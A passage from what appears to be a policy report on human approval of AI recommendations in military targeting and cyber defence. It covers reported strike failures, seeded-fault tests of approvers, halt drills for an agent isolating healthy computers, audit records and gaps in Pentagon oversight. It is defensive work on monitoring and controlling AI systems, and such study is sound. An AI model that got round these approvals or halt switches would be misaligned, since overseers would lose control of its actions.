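Supporters of the technology make a serious case for its speed. Cooper said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command, cited in the Washington Institute article, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A missile warning that arrives half an hour late is useless to the crew. The article still concludes that analysts must know when to question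 a machine's recommendation.

Both sides are right about different tasks. A warning to a pilot should go out at once, since a false one does little harm. The base at Minab, by contrast, had been on file for years. Delaying that strike by a day to get a new photograph would have sacrificed some surprise and perhaps let some of the people and boats disperse, but the buildings would still have been there. A force that measures its success by the number of targets struck on the first day has no reason to distinguish urgent tasks from those that can wait. Feldstein's complaint that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" therefore applies to approval too, because an approver who holds up a target works against the measure commanders use to judge the day.

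### What a better approval step could have caught

The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that the reported accounts are true. The Israeli military disputes the accounts about Lavender, and the Pentagon has not confirmed those about Minab.

| Reported failure | Could better approval have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Reviewers checked only that a target was male | Yes, if they had to cite evidence of membership from a source other than Lavender |
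| Lavender marked people with weak links or none | Partly. A reviewer who read the raw intelligence would catch some cases |
| The army preferred to strike people at home with their families | No. Senior officers set that policy |
| Nobody approved the total harm from thousands of strikes | Only with a separate approval of the daily total |
| The target file for the Minab base was years out of date | Yes, if the approver had to see the date of the newest image |
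| Staff ignored warnings to check old intelligence | Yes, if an open warning blocked approval |
| The 2019 note was in a tool with no link to the target database | No. The approver had no way to see it |
| Staff cuts left fewer people to prevent civilian harm | No. Approval depends on their work |

In both wars, the failures that approval could have caught are failures to look at something specific. The approvers did not obviously need more rank or a better understanding of AI. They needed evidence from outside the system and a rule that stopped the process until they had it. For the kind of error reported at Minab, the rule could read:

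> The software shall not send a fixed target for approval unless the target's file contains an image less than 30 days old that a named analyst has examined for signs of civilian use. No one may dismiss a warning about old intelligence without recording the newer evidence that resolved it.

If examining an image took five minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 83 hours, which eleven analysts could complete in one eight-hour shift. Getting the images would take longer, since satellites pass over only at certain times and clouds can block the view. But a force that plans its opening strikes weeks ahead has time for both. Analysts following the rule would probably have spotted a school behind a fence. The rule would not have helped where a building looks the same from above after its use has changed, as when families move into a warehouse.

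Different people should be responsible for the failures that occur before a strike reaches the approver. Whoever runs the target database has to connect it to the tools in which analysts record what they notice. Senior commanders have to answer for policies on striking homes, because an analyst with a list of names can't refuse a policy. An inquiry that examined only the final approval would find a person who approved a strike on a site listed in the file as a naval base. It might recommend more training for that person without making the 2019 note available in the target database.

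## Testing whether approval works

Neither the Israeli military nor the Pentagon has published how often its approvers reject a wrong target. A unit can collect that figure for its own system, and should start before the system enters service. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the right standard, but serious errors are rare, so a headquarters might wait years to see a difference. Meanwhile, it has to measure things that should reduce harm, mainly the share of wrong recommendations that approvers catch and how quickly they can stop the system.

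The accountable owner should set the pass marks before the first test, because an owner who has already seen the staff's score may be tempted to accept it as good enough.

### Before fielding

The first test should use the people who will approve actions and the screen they will use. The AutoPractices Project recommends that testers involve users and check how well those users understand the system, as well as whether it works technically. For a cyber defence agent, testers could give the night analysts 120 stored requests, 60 correct and 60 with a deliberately inserted fault. The correct requests show whether the analysts also refuse actions they should approve.

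If the analysts catch all 60 faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Analysts who miss one fault in twenty on average would catch 60 in a row with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit, because it puts the highest plausible failure rate after n trials without a failure at about 3/n. To show that they miss fewer than 1% of faults, analysts would have to catch 300 in a row.

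The score also measures the group, not each analyst. If ten analysts see six faults each, an analyst who catches all six could still miss almost 40% of faults in the long run, because six is too small a sample to judge one person.

### Whether approvers miss the agent's own errors

Approvers can do well on seeded faults and badly on the agent's real errors. The coincident-failure ratio from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* works for human approvers as well as AI checkers:

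ρ = share of the agent's own errors that approvers miss ÷ share of independently planted errors that they miss

A ratio above 1 means that approvers tend to miss the cases the agent gets wrong.

In a hypothetical trial, the agent handles 800 stored alarms for which the testers know the right answer, and it gets 40 wrong. The testers also plant 80 errors that they wrote without the agent's help.

| Type of error | Agent's own errors missed | Planted errors missed | ρ |
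|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person identified | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Affected mission overlooked | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 3.2 |
| Both types | 20 of 40 (50%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 2.2 |

Ghanem wants a separate ratio, with a confidence interval, for each type of fault, because the combined ratio obscures these more useful results. For overlooked missions, the interval runs from roughly 1.8 to 5.7, so the problem is probably real. For identity errors, it runs from about 0.3 to 2.9, which is too wide to rule out a problem with the analysts.

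A high ratio can have more than one cause. The agent's summary may lead analysts to overlook the mission, but those 20 cases may also be harder than the planted ones. Some problems are hard for everybody. Ghanem cites a classic experiment in which 27 programs, written independently from the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

Testers can separate the two explanations by giving both sets of cases to analysts who see the evidence but not the agent's output. If those analysts also miss about 80% of the agent's errors, the cases are hard and the unit needs better evidence, such as a phone call to the operations desk. If they miss only 25%, the agent's output is misleading the approvers. The unit could then repeat the trial with approvers who record their own judgement before seeing the agent's output, and check whether the ratio falls.

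### In exercises

An exercise exposes analysts to the queue and interruptions that are missing from a quiet test room, and lets the unit compare how long they take to review an action with the time available. Ghanem's indicator is the median review time relative to the decision window, together with the length of the queue.

The median response time can look acceptable even when many answers are late. Suppose an exercise produces 100 requests, each with a ten-minute limit. The median answer takes four minutes, but 20 answers take more than ten. For those 20 requests, the unit has no working approval step. Very fast answers are also a warning sign. If nobody can open and read the evidence in under forty seconds, someone who approves after six seconds hasn't read it. The unit should report the share of answers that came too late and the share that came too fast.

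A halt drill tests whether staff can stop the agent. On a simulated network, the agent starts isolating healthy computers, one every ten seconds. The staff take 100 seconds to notice and 50 to decide, and the switch takes another 30 to work. In those three minutes the agent disconnects 18 computers. A faster switch could save three of them at most, while an alert that let staff notice within 20 seconds would save eight. Timing should continue until the last queued command has stopped, because the agent may already have sent several commands when somebody presses the switch.

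The AutoPractices Project says testers should keep testing the means of intervention under conditions that match expected use. If staff defend a network at night, some drills should therefore be unannounced and held at 03:00, with the usual supervisor absent. If staff stop the agent in time in eight of ten drills, the best estimate of their success rate is 80%, but with so few drills the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

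### In operation

Once the system is in service, the easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of its recommendations that people reject or change. It means little without the system's error rate. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. If people override 0.2% of the recommendations, they override 20. Even if all 20 were wrong, people caught only 4% of the errors.

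A high override rate does not prove that review is good, because people may be rejecting correct recommendations. A rate of zero over a short period is also ambiguous. If an agent errs once in 1,000 requests, there is an 82% chance that an analyst who has handled 200 has never seen an error. Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, but that is too strong for a very reliable agent.

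The unit has to re-examine decisions with more time and better evidence to learn the error rate in live use. Suppose analysts handled 4,000 requests last month, refusing 120 and approving 3,880. Auditors recheck all the refusals and find that 60 were right. They also recheck 200 randomly chosen approvals and find that six, or 3%, were wrong, which suggests about 116 wrong approvals in the month. The analysts therefore caught 60 of about 176 requests that should have been refused, or 34%. Because the sample contained only six wrong approvals, the true share could be from about 20% to 60%.

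This result can change the approval rule. In the earlier calculation about the officer's account, a catch rate of 34% instead of 50% would cut the longest worthwhile wait from about twelve minutes to about eight and a half.

The unit can keep seeding faults in the live queue if the approval service blocks them and notifies the analyst of each one immediately after the analyst answers. The unit should stop seeding during a real attack. At one fault a night, collecting 60 takes two months.

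Ghanem sets out seven conditions for an effective review, each with an indicator:

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The approver can do the task without the machine and regularly practises it | Share of seeded faults caught unaided |
| Time | The decision window is longer than a competent review | Median review time against the window; length of the queue |
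| Information | The approver sees the evidence, its origin, the machine's uncertainty and the pre-authorised limits | Missing fields in the decision records |
| Judgement first | The approver records a view before seeing the recommendation | Share of decisions with such a record; how often the view differs from the machine's |
| Vigilance | The approver meets varying reliability and seeded faults | Seeded faults caught over time; override rate against error rate |
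| Independence | The reviewer and accountable owner are outside the team that builds or operates the models | Reporting lines; a register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | A tested halt works before the harm occurs | Time to halt in exercises; a log of drills |

Some of these indicators are easy to satisfy without real review. For example, an analyst can record a first judgement every time by typing "probably genuine" before each recommendation. The seeded-fault results deserve the most weight because they compare the approver's answer with a known correct one.

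If approvers keep failing on small, frequent actions, more training may be the wrong remedy. Ghanem expects that at high volume, auditing a sample of actions taken within pre-authorised limits will catch more errors than approving every action. Nobody has tested this directly, but a unit that already audits its approvals could try both methods on the same type of action.

### After an incident

Suppose a duty officer approves revoking the certificate for the field devices, and a rescue team loses contact with its headquarters. Investigators will want to know why the officer said yes. They should also show the stored request to ten other qualified officers who don't know what happened, mixed in with ordinary requests. If eight of the ten approve it too, replacing the officer would achieve little and the unit should change the request. This test also guards against the hindsight that Hawley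 saw in the proposed reprimand of the Patriot tactical director.

Investigators can only do this if the records preserve what the officer saw. An outsider would need at least the following:

| Question | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| What did the officer approve? | The exact command and target, and the command that ran |
| What did the officer see? | A copy of the screen at that moment, with the source and date of each item |
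| What produced the recommendation? | The model version, settings, instructions and data |
| Did the officer have the authority? | Name, post, delegated powers and training, and the same for any second approver |
| Was there time? | When the request appeared, when the officer opened each piece of evidence and answered, when the command ran, and how many requests were waiting |
| What did the officer check elsewhere? | Whom the officer telephoned or what they consulted, and the answer |
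| What happened next? | The effects, who noticed them, and when staff reversed the action |

The unit has to save a copy of the screen the approver saw, because the list of affected missions in a live database may have changed by morning. The unit also has to keep refused and expired requests, since it can't calculate an override rate from approvals alone. Neither the agent nor the approver should be able to edit the log.

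### What American institutions check

American purchasing rules don't require most of this. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took a hypothetical AI targeting system through the planning phase of the software acquisition pathway, the Defense Department's main route for buying software. They compared this system with ordinary flight-planning software and rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

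Human oversight was rated partial. The department has many principles on oversight, but the pathway doesn't require an oversight plan or a review to check that people can override the system, so a programme could enter development without either. Only testing was rated explicit, and even the AI-specific advice on testing is in supplementary documents that an office has to find for itself.

Lugo and Davis also found no clear requirement to link each release to its data, model weights, software and settings. Without that link, the office might be unable to tell whether poisoned data or a software attack caused a targeting failure. This is the third question in the table above, and an office should write the answer into its contract, because the supplier may be the only one with the information.

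A single author with experience of defence purchasing did all the coding, so these ratings reflect one expert's judgement. The study examined documents rather than real programmes, some of which may go beyond the guidance.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the department's actual arrangements for responsible AI use in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. According to the report, a central AI office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February. GAO recommended that the central office define the role of its coordinating council and deal with its staff shortage.

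Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether anyone would. Four had not identified the operational risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks. This is a serious gap for approval because much targeting and intelligence work happens on those networks.

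GAO cautioned that the ten systems can't represent all 378, and most of the answers date from the summer of 2025. A "yes" on monitoring also doesn't show whether the people who monitor would catch an error. The department agreed with both recommendations.

Independent testers may not fill the gap. An earlier GAO report found that the Pentagon's drive to field weapons faster risks outpacing its independent office for operational testing, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

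The department does not appear to operate a public, department-wide scheme for reporting AI incidents. Besides the repository in the Senate bill, a May 2026 subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a reporting programme. It would cover near misses, protect people who report in good faith, and give analysts access to logs. For the most serious category of incident, the department would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued using the system.

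The proposal defines an incident by what the AI system does. Under that definition, it would not be an incident if an analyst approved 300 correct requests without reading them, although the analyst would probably approve the next wrong request too. A unit's own scheme should therefore also cover failures of approval, and the unit can start it without waiting for Congress.

### Where test results mislead

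Exercises can't reproduce the fear of people who believe a missile is coming straight at them, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. A unit can reproduce some of the fatigue of real operations by testing analysts at the end of a real night shift. Real danger might make a planner who has a day to decide more careful than in an exercise, but for decisions that take minutes, it is safer to assume that people will do worse than they did in exercises.

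If testers reuse the same retired account names in seeded faults, or always plant the faults early in the shift, analysts will learn to spot the pattern instead of the error. The unit can check for this by showing an analyst twenty wrong requests, some planted and some real, and asking which are which. Someone guessing at random would get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high means the testers need new faults. Ghanem advises rotating test cases and keeping them secret because an opponent who learns them can prepare for them.

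Testers also can't plant faults they haven't thought of. If none of them considers that an old naval base might now contain a school, the analysts can score 60 out of 60 on the test and still approve a strike on such a site. Past incidents and near misses, including those from other units, are a good source of less obvious faults.

When the model changes, the old results no longer apply, because the new version may make different errors or explain them more persuasively. Ghanem would measure the coincident-failure ratio again after every change of model, supplier or fine-tuning (further training on specialised data). But if the supplier updates the model every month and the unit needs two months to collect 60 seeded faults, the unit will never finish testing any version.

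The contract should therefore let the unit keep the old version until it has tested the new one. Reusing the stored requests from the first test makes this practical. At four minutes each, 120 requests take eight hours, or two hours each for four analysts. The testers must first run the new model on the same alarms, since its recommendations and explanations may differ. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the analysts have passed the test, the new version should only give advice until they pass.
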